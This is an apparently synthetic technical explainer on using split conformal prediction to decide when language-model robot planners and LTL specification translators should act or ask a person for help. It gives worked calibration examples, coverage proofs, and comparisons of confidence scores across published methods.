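# Conformal prediction for deciding when language-model robot planners and specification translators ask for help

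## Robots that take instructions in language, and the problem of when to ask

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of candidate answers. The set contains the correct answer at a rate the user chooses in advance. Since 2023, roboticists have used the method to decide when a robot that takes orders in ordinary language should go ahead and when it should stop and ask a person.

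These robots rely on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. People instruct a robot much as they would a colleague, leaving out most of what seems obvious to them, and the model fills the gaps. It usually does so sensibly, but its mistakes are as fluent as its correct answers, so the wording gives little warning of an error.

### The language model as planner and as translator

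A language model works as a *planner* when it proposes the robot's next action. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the model a prompt that lists the objects in view, repeats the person's instruction and shows a few worked examples from other scenes. The model replies with possible next steps in plain English, and separate control software turns the chosen step into arm movements. In one sample prompt, a robot in an office kitchen faces a counter with a top drawer and a middle drawer. A Coke, a bottle of unsweetened tea and a Pepsi are on the counter, and the person says to put the Coke in the drawer. The candidates include putting the Coke in the top drawer and in the "bottom drawer", which the scene description does not list. The planner works from that description alone, so it can only guess at objects the description omits.

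A *translator* instead rewrites the instruction as a formula in a formal language. A symbolic planner, which is conventional software, then computes a course of action that satisfies the formula. The advantage is that this second step can be exact. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) explains that symbolic methods start from a model of the robot and a formula, and produce a controller that carries out the task by construction. Most users lack the expertise to write the formula, so the language model writes it for them.

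*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out a second advantage of separating translation from planning, which is that engineers can tell which of the two was at fault when a mission goes wrong. The separation also concentrates the risk in the translation. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot whose language model must work out, for example, that "blue one" in an instruction refers to a blue sofa. If the model picks the wrong object or gets the order of events wrong, the planner receives the wrong task and carries it out correctly. The translator of Schön and colleagues always produces a well-formed formula, but they note that its meaning can still differ from what the user intended.

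### Reading a formula in linear temporal logic

The translators discussed here write in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for tasks that unfold over time. Its building blocks are atomic propositions, statements that are true or false at any given moment, such as "the robot is in storage". The usual logical signs ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if ... then") combine them. The formulas also use temporal operators, mainly three.

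| Operator | Written | Holds when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | □φ | φ is true at every moment | □¬parking_lot_2: never enter parking lot 2 |
| Eventually | ◇φ | φ is true at some moment, now or later | ◇street_5: visit street 5 |
| Until | φ U ψ | ψ is true at some moment, and φ is true at every moment before it | ¬parking_lot_2 U house_4: keep out of parking lot 2 until you reach house 4 |

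"Until" is stricter here than in everyday English. The last formula requires the robot to reach house 4 eventually, whereas a person who says "stay out until you get there" may not mean that the robot has to get there. Formulas can also contain other formulas. Schön and colleagues give the example □(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4)), which means that each time the robot comes to street 5, it must avoid parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4.

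Sundarsingh and colleagues use the instruction "Pick up the red box and place it in storage", which becomes

◇(p_red_box ∧ ◇(storage ∧ pd)).

The proposition p_red_box is true when the robot has picked up the red box, storage is true when the robot is in the storage area, and pd is true when the robot has put down what it was carrying. The formula means that eventually the robot has picked up the red box and, from that moment on, eventually it is in storage and has put its load down. Nesting the second "eventually" inside the first fixes the order. A robot could satisfy the flatter formula ◇p_red_box ∧ ◇(storage ∧ pd) by leaving some other object in storage first and picking up the red box afterwards. A misplaced bracket can therefore change the mission, and someone who does not read LTL would probably not notice.

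### The bowl and the microwave

In the field's standard example, from Ren and colleagues, a person asks a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave". A plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, and the person means the plastic one. The surroundings, the words and the intended goal together make up a *scenario*.

A robot that guesses carries out whichever action the language model scored highest. If it picks the plastic bowl, the food gets hot and nobody learns that the robot guessed. If it picks the metal bowl, it may damage the microwave or start a fire. Guessing takes none of the person's time, but the person can't set how often the robot goes wrong.

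If the robot instead always asks, it heats the right bowl as long as the person answers truthfully and the robot can carry out the answer. But it also asks when only one bowl is on the counter, and it asks again at every step of a longer job. At some point, answering the questions takes the person longer than heating the food themselves.

A robot that asks only when uncertain would ask when there are two bowls and proceed when there is one. Ren and colleagues split this ideal into two aims. The robot should seek enough help to reach a success rate that the user has specified, but no more than that rate requires. Each aim is easy to meet alone, the first by always asking and the second by never asking, but meeting both is difficult.

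Researchers differ on whether a robot should ask which bowl to microwave when one is metal and the other is plastic. Ren and colleagues treat the instruction as ambiguous. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) classes it as one that becomes clear once the robot considers safety, since only the plastic bowl belongs in a microwave. On that view, a capable robot would take the plastic bowl without asking. The paper also includes a variant with stainless steel, plastic and ceramic bowls, where safety rules out the steel but leaves a real choice between the other two. In another variant, the person tells the robot to put a metal bowl in the microwave. This instruction is clear but unsafe, so asking which bowl the person meant would not help.

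The same authors distinguish several ways a robot can get this decision wrong. It *overasks* when it is uncertain even though the task is unambiguous, and it *oversteps* when it is certain but wrong. It can also ask the wrong question at the right time, such as by offering a choice of Coke, Sprite and an apple to someone who wants a soda.

Asking helps only if the answer is informative. *OntoPlan* (2026) is a planning system that can request clarification before it plans. On ten ambiguous tasks, it reached the goal in one when its questions got a fixed automatic reply and in eight when a user answered them. The difference is large, though it comes from a small sample.

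### An unclear instruction or a mistaken model

A robot may have reason to doubt its plan because the instruction is ambiguous or because its language model may get a clear instruction wrong. If there are two drawers, "put the Coke in the drawer" does not specify which one, and improving the model will not reveal which one the person has in mind. If the robot fetches a Pepsi when the person asked for a Coke, the instruction was clear, and a better model would avoid the mistake. Statisticians call uncertainty that lies in the task *aleatoric* and uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge *epistemic*.

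Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, observe that an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, while ignorance of a fact calls for looking the fact up or handing the task over. A single confidence number isn't enough to determine which response is appropriate. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, add a further case, in which the robot lacks the motor skills for the task. Clarifying the instruction doesn't help then, so their robot asks for a human demonstration from which it can learn the missing skill.

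Most methods that use conformal prediction to trigger questions use a single confidence score for uncertainty that comes from a vague instruction and uncertainty that comes from the model's own limitations. If the score is split between two bowls, the robot asks, whatever the cause. Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, criticise earlier methods, including those of Ren and colleagues and of Liang and colleagues, for overlooking the separate sources of uncertainty. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method and warn that it could lead to inadequately safe behaviour in safety-critical systems.

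The crude approach of asking for help without working out why the model is uncertain still has merit. The person who gave the order can usually resolve either an ambiguous request or a confused model, because she knows which bowl she meant and will recognise the correct action if the model has muddled a clear request. In the second case, she has to answer a question that sounds foolish. The approach fails when she also lacks the missing information, or when the model is confused and its score does not show it.

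### Why raw confidence cannot decide

The simplest rule would be to set a confidence threshold by hand, so that the robot acts if the model is at least 90 percent confident and otherwise asks. But the same threshold can give different error rates in different models, because the stated confidence of current language models often does not match their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence between 90 and 100 percent, its confidence averaged about 98 percent and it was right about 82 percent of the time. A robot with that record and a 90 percent threshold would be wrong nearly one in five times that it acted without asking. Anthropic's Fable 5 had accuracy close to its stated confidence in the easier of the two test conditions and was mildly overconfident in the other.

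A fixed confidence threshold also gives different error rates on different tasks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, with preregistered analyses. Average confidence was 88 percent and average accuracy 79 percent, but the gap varied greatly with difficulty. On the hardest version of a task that involved guessing a person's age at death, the models reported 34.2 percent confidence when the true probability of being right was 9.6 percent. On easy question sets they were underconfident. A robot with a fixed threshold would therefore ask needless questions on easy jobs and fail to ask on difficult ones. Newer models may not fix this. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared fifteen models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

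These studies concern question answering, and they measure confidence that a model states in words. The robot methods usually take their scores from the probability the model assigns to an option, or from how often it repeats the same answer, so the studies' figures do not apply to them, but the problem of overconfidence does. Yuan and colleagues found that a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) acting as a checker on a robot could approve one of several proposed actions when none of them would have worked. Sundarsingh and colleagues do not accept the translator's most frequent answer, because language models often give wrong answers with high confidence.

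A model's probability estimates can be poorly calibrated and still rank outcomes well. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of solving open problems in geometry and then try to solve them. Over the 87 problems that counted, its average estimate was 0.617 and its success rate was 0.103. But in a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71 percent of the time. Mathematical conjectures are very different from kitchen tasks, but the result is relevant because conformal prediction uses the order in which the model's scores place the options and does not interpret the scores as probabilities.

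### The rule for asking or acting

Conformal prediction replaces the hand-set bar with a *threshold* computed from scenarios whose correct answers people have already labelled. The user first chooses a *failure allowance*, α, such as 15 percent. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose confidence reaches the threshold, and these options form the *prediction set*. If the set contains exactly one option, a *singleton*, the robot acts on it without asking. If it contains several, the robot shows them to the person and does what the person picks. If none of them is correct, the person stops the robot.

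In an invented example with the two bowls, the planner gives the plastic bowl a confidence of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, with the rest spread over unlikely options. At a threshold of 0.2, both bowls stay in the set, so the robot asks. At 0.4, only the plastic bowl remains, and the robot puts it in the microwave. A user who tolerates fewer failures gets a lower threshold, or the same one, so the robot tends to keep more options and ask more often. If the planner instead gives the metal bowl 0.9 and the plastic bowl 0.05, the robot heats the metal bowl without asking under either threshold. The method limits how often such mistakes happen across many scenarios, but it cannot rule one out in any given scenario.

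Research on conformal prediction for language-model planners began in 2023 with KnowNo, by Ren and colleagues. It continues in work such as *CoFineLLM* (2025), which retrains the language model so that the robot needs to ask less often. Similar research on translators began in 2025 with ConformalNL2LTL, in which Sundarsingh and colleagues apply the rule to each successive piece of a formula. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) builds on that research.

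## How calibration produces a set with guaranteed coverage

The threshold in the asking rule comes from split conformal prediction. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik described an early form of conformal prediction in 1998, and Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version in 2002. Full conformal prediction requires retraining the model once for every candidate answer, which is infeasible for a large language model. The split version leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate batch of labelled data to set the threshold.

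### From labelled scenarios to a threshold

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure for classifiers in general. The steps for a robot planner are as follows.

1. Engineers collect N scenarios of the kind the robot will meet, and people label the correct option in each one. This is the calibration set.
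2. The planner assigns a confidence to every option in each scenario. The engineers record one minus the confidence of the correct option, which is the *nonconformity score*. A high score means that the planner gave the correct option little confidence.
3. The engineers sort the N scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean "round up". This value is the calibrated quantile, q̂.
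4. The threshold is 1 − q̂, and every option whose confidence reaches it enters the prediction set.

Suppose that N is nine, and that the scores (invented here) are, in order,

0.04, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.41, 0.55, 0.70, 0.93.

The planner gave the correct option a confidence of 0.96 in the first scenario but only 0.07 in the last, where it was badly wrong. With α = 0.2, k is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. The eighth smallest score is 0.70, so the confidence threshold is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

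Suppose a person asks the robot for the Pepsi, and the planner gives the Pepsi 0.88, the Coke 0.08 and the tea 0.04. Only the Pepsi reaches the threshold of 0.30, so the set contains one option and the robot fetches the can. For the order about the bowl, the plastic one has 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, as before. Both reach the threshold, so the robot asks for help.

If a stricter user sets α = 0.1, k is 9 and the quantile is the largest score, 0.93. The threshold drops to 0.07, so the Coke enters the first set and the robot asks about an order that was already clear. With so few calibration scenarios, the one that the planner misjudged worst determines the threshold by itself.

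With nine scores and α = 0.05, the formula requires the tenth smallest score, which does not exist. The usual convention is to treat the missing score as infinite, so every set includes every option. The guarantee then holds, but only because the robot always asks for help. Avoiding this requires k ≤ N, which Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, writes as N ≥ (1−α)/α. The minimum number of scenarios is therefore 4 for α = 0.2, 6 for 0.15, 9 for 0.1, 19 for 0.05 and 99 for 0.01.

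### The rank argument

The proof that the set contains the correct option often enough is short. Assume for the moment that no two scores are equal.

The set includes the correct option when that option's confidence is at least 1 − q̂, or equivalently, when its nonconformity score is at most q̂. Coverage therefore depends on how often a new scenario's score is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score.

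Put the new score in with the N calibration scores, and rank all N+1 from smallest to largest. If the new scenario is interchangeable with the calibration scenarios, its score is equally likely to take any of the N+1 ranks. It lies at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is k or lower. Therefore

P(correct option in the set) = k/(N+1) = ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉/(N+1) ≥ 1 − α.

In the worked example, coverage is 8/10, exactly the target. Rounding up adds less than one rank, so coverage stays below 1 − α + 1/(N+1). With 400 calibration scenarios, any excess over the target is less than a quarter of a percentage point.

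The argument also explains the N+1. Suppose there are ten calibration scores and α is 0.2, so the target coverage is 80 percent. The new score has eleven possible ranks among them. Setting the threshold at the eighth smallest calibration score, which is 80 percent of the way through the ten, would cover only eight of those ranks, or 73 percent. The formula gives the ninth smallest, which covers nine of the eleven, or 82 percent.

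Tied scores can only raise coverage. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) breaks each tie at random, which keeps all the ranks equally likely. The set also includes any option whose score equals q̂, which raises coverage by at most the number of tied scores divided by N+1. This increase can matter when a robot's confidence is the share of repeated answers that agree, because ten repetitions allow only eleven different values. If 40 of 400 calibration scores were tied at the quantile, coverage could exceed the target by up to ten percentage points. The robot would then be safer than its user had requested, but it would ask extra questions.

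### Where the assumptions enter

Only the step from "interchangeable" to "equally likely to take any rank" depends on where the scenarios came from. The formal condition is *exchangeability*. A sequence of random quantities is exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint distribution (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a finite pool, although they are not independent, since each draw changes what is left.

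An engineer can create exchangeability by shuffling. If a team writes 500 scenarios, shuffles them, calibrates on 400 and tests on the other 100, the two groups are exchangeable, no matter how varied the scenarios are. Shuffling does not ensure this for scenarios from a customer's kitchen, which were not among the 500. A later section covers what happens when deployment differs from calibration.

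The new scenario must also get the same treatment as the old ones. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) apply a related method to the written reasoning of language models. They require the scoring function, preprocessing and labelling protocol to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data. For a robot planner, this means fixing the model version, the prompt and the worked examples inside it. If engineers try two prompts on the calibration set and keep the one with the lower scores, they have chosen it partly because it happened to do well on those scenarios. New scenarios will tend to score higher, and the rank argument fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues include a similar case as an exercise, in which the user chooses between two models by their error on the calibration data and loses the guarantee. A team that wants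 to tune its prompt needs a separate set of scenarios for tuning.

The guarantee also depends on the labels, because the "correct option" in the proof is whichever option the labellers marked as correct. If they habitually mark the wrong drawer, the prediction sets will contain the wrong drawer at the guaranteed rate.

The coverage guarantee holds however inaccurate the planner is, but a bad enough planner makes the robot useless. Suppose a planner's confidences are pure noise, drawn independently for each of five options. At α = 0.2, the set includes the correct option about 80 percent of the time, as promised, but it includes each of the other options just as often. The average set then holds four of the five options, and less than 1 percent of scenarios produce a set with only one, so the robot almost always has to ask for help.

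Overconfidence does no harm if it preserves the order of the scores. Squaring every confidence in the worked example would move the threshold from 0.30 to 0.09 and leave every prediction set unchanged. The sets do get worse when a planner is confident in the scenarios it gets wrong and hesitant in those it gets right. Its correct options then get low scores in calibration, which lowers the threshold and lets unneeded options into the sets. Angelopoulos and Bates conclude that the guarantee holds for any score, but that the usefulness of the sets depends mainly on the choice of score.

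### One calibration set, or the average over many

The 80 percent coverage in the worked example is an average over random draws of both the nine calibration scenarios and the new scenario. Statisticians call such a guarantee *marginal*. Engineers usually calibrate once and keep the threshold, which fixes the robot's long-run coverage at a number that may be above or below 80 percent. If the nine scenarios are unusually easy, their scores will be low, the threshold will be too high, and the robot will leave out correct options more often than its user agreed to.

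This risk can be calculated if the scenarios are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties. The robot's long-run coverage then has a Beta distribution with parameters k and N+1−k. This is because each calibration score's percentile among all the scores the planner could produce is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the long-run coverage is the k-th smallest of these N percentiles. Vladimir Vovk derived the result for split conformal prediction in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), which also traces it to 1940s work on tolerance regions.

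For the nine scores, coverage follows a Beta(8, 2) distribution. Its mean is 80 percent, as the marginal guarantee requires, but the distribution is wide. About 44 percent of calibration sets give coverage below 80 percent, 20 percent give coverage below 70 percent, and 7 percent below 60 percent.

Ren and colleagues therefore use a stronger guarantee, conditional on the calibration set that the engineers actually drew. They calibrate at an internal level α̂ that is stricter than the user's α. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set,

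coverage ≥ Beta⁻¹(δ; N+1−v, v), where v = ⌊(N+1)α̂⌋.

Here Beta⁻¹(δ; a, b) is the value below which a Beta(a, b) random variable falls with probability δ, and the half-brackets mean "round down". The experiments use N = 400 and δ = 0.01 (99 percent confidence).

A user who allows 15 percent failures needs the largest v that keeps the right-hand side at 0.85 or more. At v = 44, the chance that coverage falls below 85 percent is just under 1 percent. At v = 45 it is about 1.3 percent, which is too high. The internal level is therefore 44/401, or 0.1097. (Any level from there to just below 45/401 gives the same result.) The engineers take the 357th smallest score, whereas the marginal formula would give the 341st. With the 341st, nearly half of all possible calibration sets would give the robot less than 85 percent coverage.

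The stricter rule raises average coverage to 357/401, or 89 percent, but its lower threshold also includes options that the user's own allowance would have excluded. The same calculation for other calibration set sizes shows that this drawback shrinks with more labelled scenarios.

| Calibration scenarios | Score used for the marginal guarantee | Score used for 99% confidence | Internal level α̂ |
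|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86th smallest | 94th smallest | 0.069 |
| 400 | 341st smallest | 357th smallest | 0.110 |
| 1,000 | 851st smallest | 877th smallest | 0.124 |

*All rows are for α = 0.15.*

The minimum number of scenarios also rises, from six for the marginal guarantee to 29. Even if the engineers use the largest score, the chance that coverage is below 0.85 is 0.85 to the power N, which first drops below 1 percent at N = 29.

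A user may also want coverage to stay close to the target, not just above it, because excess coverage leads to unnecessary questions. Marques calculates that for a target of 85 percent, 330 scenarios keep long-run coverage within five percentage points with 99 percent probability, while keeping it within one point takes 8,451. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 as a general rule, which typically gives coverage between 88 and 92 percent when the target is 90 percent. Collecting that many examples is easy with photographs that already have labels, but it is a lot of work when each example is a household scene for which somebody must decide what the robot ought to do.

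Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the conditional guarantee also needs more than exchangeability. For example, if only ten scenarios exist, and engineers draw nine at random for calibration and meet the tenth in deployment, the draws are exchangeable and the marginal guarantee of 80 percent holds. But the nine calibration scenarios determine the tenth, so coverage given those nine is 100 percent for eight of the ten possible leftovers and zero for the other two. Independent draws from one distribution prevent this dependence. Marques shows that the Beta law for the long-run share of covered scenarios also holds for an unlimited exchangeable stream of scenarios.

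### Small sets and few questions

Always returning every option would satisfy the coverage guarantee, so something else has to justify this particular way of building sets. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, supply the justification. They look for the rule with the smallest average set among all rules that miss the correct answer with probability at most α. If the true probability of each answer in each situation is known, the best rule is to keep every answer whose probability reaches a single threshold, the same in all situations. (They assume that no lump of probability sits exactly at the threshold.)

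The proof considers adding options to the prediction sets one at a time. Adding an option in a given situation increases the set's size by one and raises coverage there by the probability that the option is correct. The sets are smallest on average, while still reaching 1 − α coverage, if the most probable options across all situations are added first, until coverage is sufficient. The probability of the last option added is the threshold.

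Step 4 of the calibration procedure has the same form, with the planner's confidence in place of the true probability. Ren and colleagues rely on the theorem for their claim that the robot asks for as little help as possible. They suggest that a large language model's confidence may approximate the true probabilities well because of how such models are trained. Other researchers have measured miscalibration in language models, which gives some reason to doubt this. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version with weaker assumptions, in which the average set size approaches the minimum as the model's probabilities approach the true ones and the calibration set grows. The coverage guarantee therefore holds for any particular planner, but the average size of its sets is at best close to the minimum.

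The optimal rule returns an empty set when no option reaches the threshold. Sadinle and colleagues find that this happens mainly when the user requires low coverage or the classes are easy to tell apart. One of their remedies is to return the single best guess instead. Ren and colleagues' robot asks for help when the set is empty.

Even with perfect probabilities, minimizing the average set size does not always minimize the number of questions. Ren and colleagues measure help by the average number of options in the set, but a robot interrupts its user once whether it offers two options or five. For example, a robot might receive 100 orders. In 60, the person means one of two drawers, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. In the other 40, she means one of four mugs, with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

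A threshold of 0.2 keeps both drawers but only the most likely mug. The sets contain the correct option in 60 + 28 = 88 orders, their average size is 1.6, and the robot asks 60 times. Another robot could always open the more likely drawer and always ask about the mugs, offering all four. Its sets would also include the correct option in 48 + 40 = 88 orders. They would be larger, averaging 2.2 options, but the robot would ask only 40 times.

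A user who dislikes being interrupted will prefer the second robot, while one who dislikes spending time reading through the options may prefer the first. A user might also object that the first robot covers every drawer order but only 70 percent of the mug orders, which the marginal guarantee permits. The review *Set-valued classification* (2021) points out that set size and error can each be measured on average or for each situation, and that each combination has its own optimal sets. If the user required 88 percent coverage for each kind of order separately, the smallest sets would contain both drawers for a drawer order and three of the mugs for a mug order, so the robot would ask every time.

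## Where the candidate options and their confidence scores come from

Calibration requires a list of options with a confidence score for each. A language model instead generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position. Engineers have to convert these probabilities into a short list of actions with one score each. The coverage guarantee holds whichever scores they choose, but the choice largely determines how many questions the robot asks.

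### The probability of a whole sentence

The obvious score for an action is the probability that the model would write the sentence describing it. For a sentence y made of the tokens σ₁ to σₖ, this is

p(y) = p(σ₁) × p(σ₂ | σ₁) × … × p(σₖ | σ₁, …, σₖ₋₁).

No factor exceeds 1, so an extra token can only lower the product or leave it unchanged. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a five-token sentence scores 0.33 and a ten-token sentence 0.11. An action that takes more words to describe therefore tends to score lower, even if it is the right one.

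Paraphrases also distort the scores, because a model divides an action's probability among the different ways of wording it. Ren and colleagues consider a robot that has to put a sponge in a drawer. "Open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" describes the same action as a sentence that mentions the opening last. Suppose a model assigns this action a probability of 0.9, spread evenly over nine phrasings, and assigns 0.1 to a rival action with a single natural wording. Each phrasing then scores 0.1, the same as the rival. Adding up the probabilities of all the phrasings would fix this, but Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, point out that the sum over every valid wording is intractable.

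### Planning as a multiple-choice question

KnowNo avoids both problems by using two prompts. The first gives worked examples, each with four clearly different options, and the model writes four options for the new scene. Software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list. The second prompt labels the options A to E and asks for the letter of the correct one. The scores are the probabilities of the five letters as the next token. Each answer is now one token long, and because the options differ in meaning, they do not split the probability of a single action.

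The fifth option, "an option not listed here", covers actions that the model leaves out of its list. In KnowNo's sample prompt about the Coke, the list omits the middle drawer, so the fifth option is the correct label if the person means that drawer. If the prediction set includes the fifth option, the person can choose it and tell the robot what to do. Without this option, some calibration scenarios would have no correct label. This approach still depends on the model giving the option reasonable confidence when the list is defective. If the model rarely does, those scenarios produce high nonconformity scores and lower the confidence threshold for all the others.

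When a robot has few skills, engineers can skip the first prompt and list every action themselves. The robot in *CoFineLLM* chooses among six actions, such as "turn left" and "pick up".

Ren and colleagues compared letter scores with sentence scores in a simulation where a robot arm rearranges coloured blocks and bowls. The instructions were vague about an object's name ("receptacle" for a bowl), direction ("next to") or number ("a few blocks"). They changed only the score, generating the options in the same way and keeping α at 0.15. The two sentence scores were p(y) and perplexity, which averages the log-probability over the tokens and so corrects for length.

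| Vague about | Variance in option length | Letter scores: set size, help rate | Sentence probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 1.52 | 1.18, 18% | 1.33, 32% | 1.35, 36% |
| Direction | 2.81 | 2.23, 69% | 2.50, 82% | 2.67, 88% |
| Number | 8.51 | 2.17, 79% | 4.06, 100% | 4.06, 100% |

Both sentence scores did worst where the options varied most in length, as expected if length were the problem. But then perplexity, which corrects for length, should have beaten the uncorrected probability, and it never did. Ren and colleagues infer that the multiple-choice format also elicits more accurate confidence from the model. That seems plausible, since the prompt lists all the options together before the model picks one. Three settings are too few to tell how much each effect contributes.

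### A biased planner with the same success rate

Multiple-choice scores can be biased by the letter assigned to each option. Ren and colleagues ran their kitchen scenarios with Google's PaLM-2L and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and found that GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E and disfavoured A and B. Because the software shuffles the options, a single correct option lands on A or B in about two scenarios out of five, and its confidence score is lower there only because of its letter. With a failure allowance of 15 percent, calibration cannot exclude the correct option in that many scenarios. It has to lower the threshold until most of these correct options pass, which also lets through wrong options labelled D or E.

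| Planner | Successful plans | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2L | 87% | 2.22 | 67% |
| PaLM-2L, tuned to follow instructions | 86% | 1.86 | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87% | 2.50 | 86% |

PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5 can't be told apart by success rate alone, but the robot using GPT-3.5 asks about 19 more questions for every 100 orders. Smaller option sets don't necessarily mean fewer interruptions. The tuned version of PaLM-2L mostly trimmed sets of three or four options, and the robot still asks a question when a set shrinks from four options to two.

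### Models that hide their token probabilities

When a company sells access to a model's text but not to its token probabilities, engineers can still ask the model the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, calculated that estimating a probability to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence takes (1.96/0.02)² = 9,604 samples per question. Conformal prediction needs only the ranking of the answers, however, so they use a few dozen samples at most. In a check on 2,000 trivia questions with 20 samples each, answers that appeared more often also had a higher average probability in the model.

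Counting sampled answers works only after those with the same meaning have been merged. Suppose ten samples give "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" four times, "microwave the plastic bowl" three times and "put the metal bowl in the microwave" three times. The top answer has a frequency of 0.4 before merging and 0.7 after. A rule that merged every answer containing "bowl" would give a single answer with a frequency of 1.0 and hide the ambiguity the robot should ask about. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) follows what is now the usual practice, in which software reads each response to a multiple-choice question as one of the options and groups responses to open questions by meaning. The same issue arises with the formulas that translators produce, and ConformalNL2LTL samples and merges these one piece at a time. Other translators turn a formula back into English and score how well it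 matches the instruction.

Frequencies from a few samples also produce many tied scores, so the threshold admits or excludes whole blocks of answers together. An answer that appears three times in ten gets 0.3 whether the other seven samples agree with one another or all differ. Su and colleagues break up these blocks with two extra terms. Their nonconformity score, in a method they call LofreeCP, is

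−(frequency) + λ₁ × (normalized entropy) − λ₂ × (similarity to the most frequent answer).

The entropy is high when the samples for a question scatter over many answers, so it helps distinguish one question from another. The similarity term breaks ties between answers to the same question that have equal frequency. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are set using a separate batch of data. On trivia questions with α = 0.2 and 20 samples, the prediction sets averaged nearly 6.5 answers with frequency alone and 4.27 with the full score.

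Doing without token probabilities did not make LofreeCP's answer sets much larger. With the larger of two Llama 2 models and the same error allowance, its sets averaged 2.19 answers, against 2.25 for ordinary conformal prediction on the token probabilities. On a second collection of questions, with α = 0.35, LofreeCP's sets were larger, averaging 5.33 answers against 4.61. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) still uses the frequency-and-similarity idea for models whose probabilities are unavailable.

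A more serious weakness of sampling is that the correct answer may never come up. Ren and colleagues tried a frequency score as a baseline, with 20 different prompts per scenario, and in some scenarios the model never chose the correct option. Su and colleagues give such cases an infinite nonconformity score. Xu and colleagues note that this limits the coverage a sampling method can guarantee to roughly the share of calibration scenarios in which the correct answer appeared. Suppose it appeared in 340 of 400 scenarios, or 85 percent. For α = 0.15, the calibration threshold is the 341st smallest score, which is infinite, so the set would have to contain every possible answer, including those the model never produced. A robot cannot display such a set, but it could ask an open question instead, which is what KnowNo's fifth option amounts to.

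Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, had earlier approached the problem by calibrating how long to keep sampling. Their procedure draws one response at a time and discards it if it is too similar to a response already kept or if its estimated quality is too low. It stops when confidence in the whole set is high enough, or after 20 draws. The researchers try many combinations of the similarity, quality and confidence thresholds on the calibration data and count how often each one produces a set with no acceptable response. They keep the combinations that pass a statistical test of whether the true failure rate is below α, with a correction for the number of combinations tried.

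A simplified version of an example from Quach and colleagues shows how the budget of 20 draws limits the guarantee. If each draw is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n draws all fail is (1−p)ⁿ. With p = 0.3, six draws bring this chance below 15 percent. With p = 0.05 it takes 37 draws, so no stopping rule could meet a 15 percent error allowance within the budget. Their method then finds no valid setting and abstains from the task. The main scores in their experiments came from token probabilities. On trivia questions, these scores gave sets less than half as large as counting draws did, averaged over the allowances tested.

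### Models that reason before they answer

KnowNo reads the letter probabilities straight after the question. Many newer models first write out a chain of reasoning, and by the time they reach the answer, the reasoning has usually settled it. The probability of an answer a is properly an average over all the reasoning r that the model might have written:

p(a) = Σ p(r) × p(a | r).

Suppose that six in ten chains of reasoning lead to the plastic bowl and four in ten to the metal one, and that after any given chain the model assigns 99 percent confidence to its conclusion. Averaging over many chains gives confidences of about 0.60 and 0.40, whereas a single run gives 0.99 for one bowl and 0.01 for the other. The guarantee still holds if each calibration scenario also gets a single run. But if many calibration scenarios were like this one, the correct option would get 0.01 in about 40 percent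 of them, and at α = 0.15 the threshold would have to fall to 0.01 or lower. Both bowls would then enter every set. The same can happen with planners that reason about an ambiguity before choosing, as in Introspective Planning.

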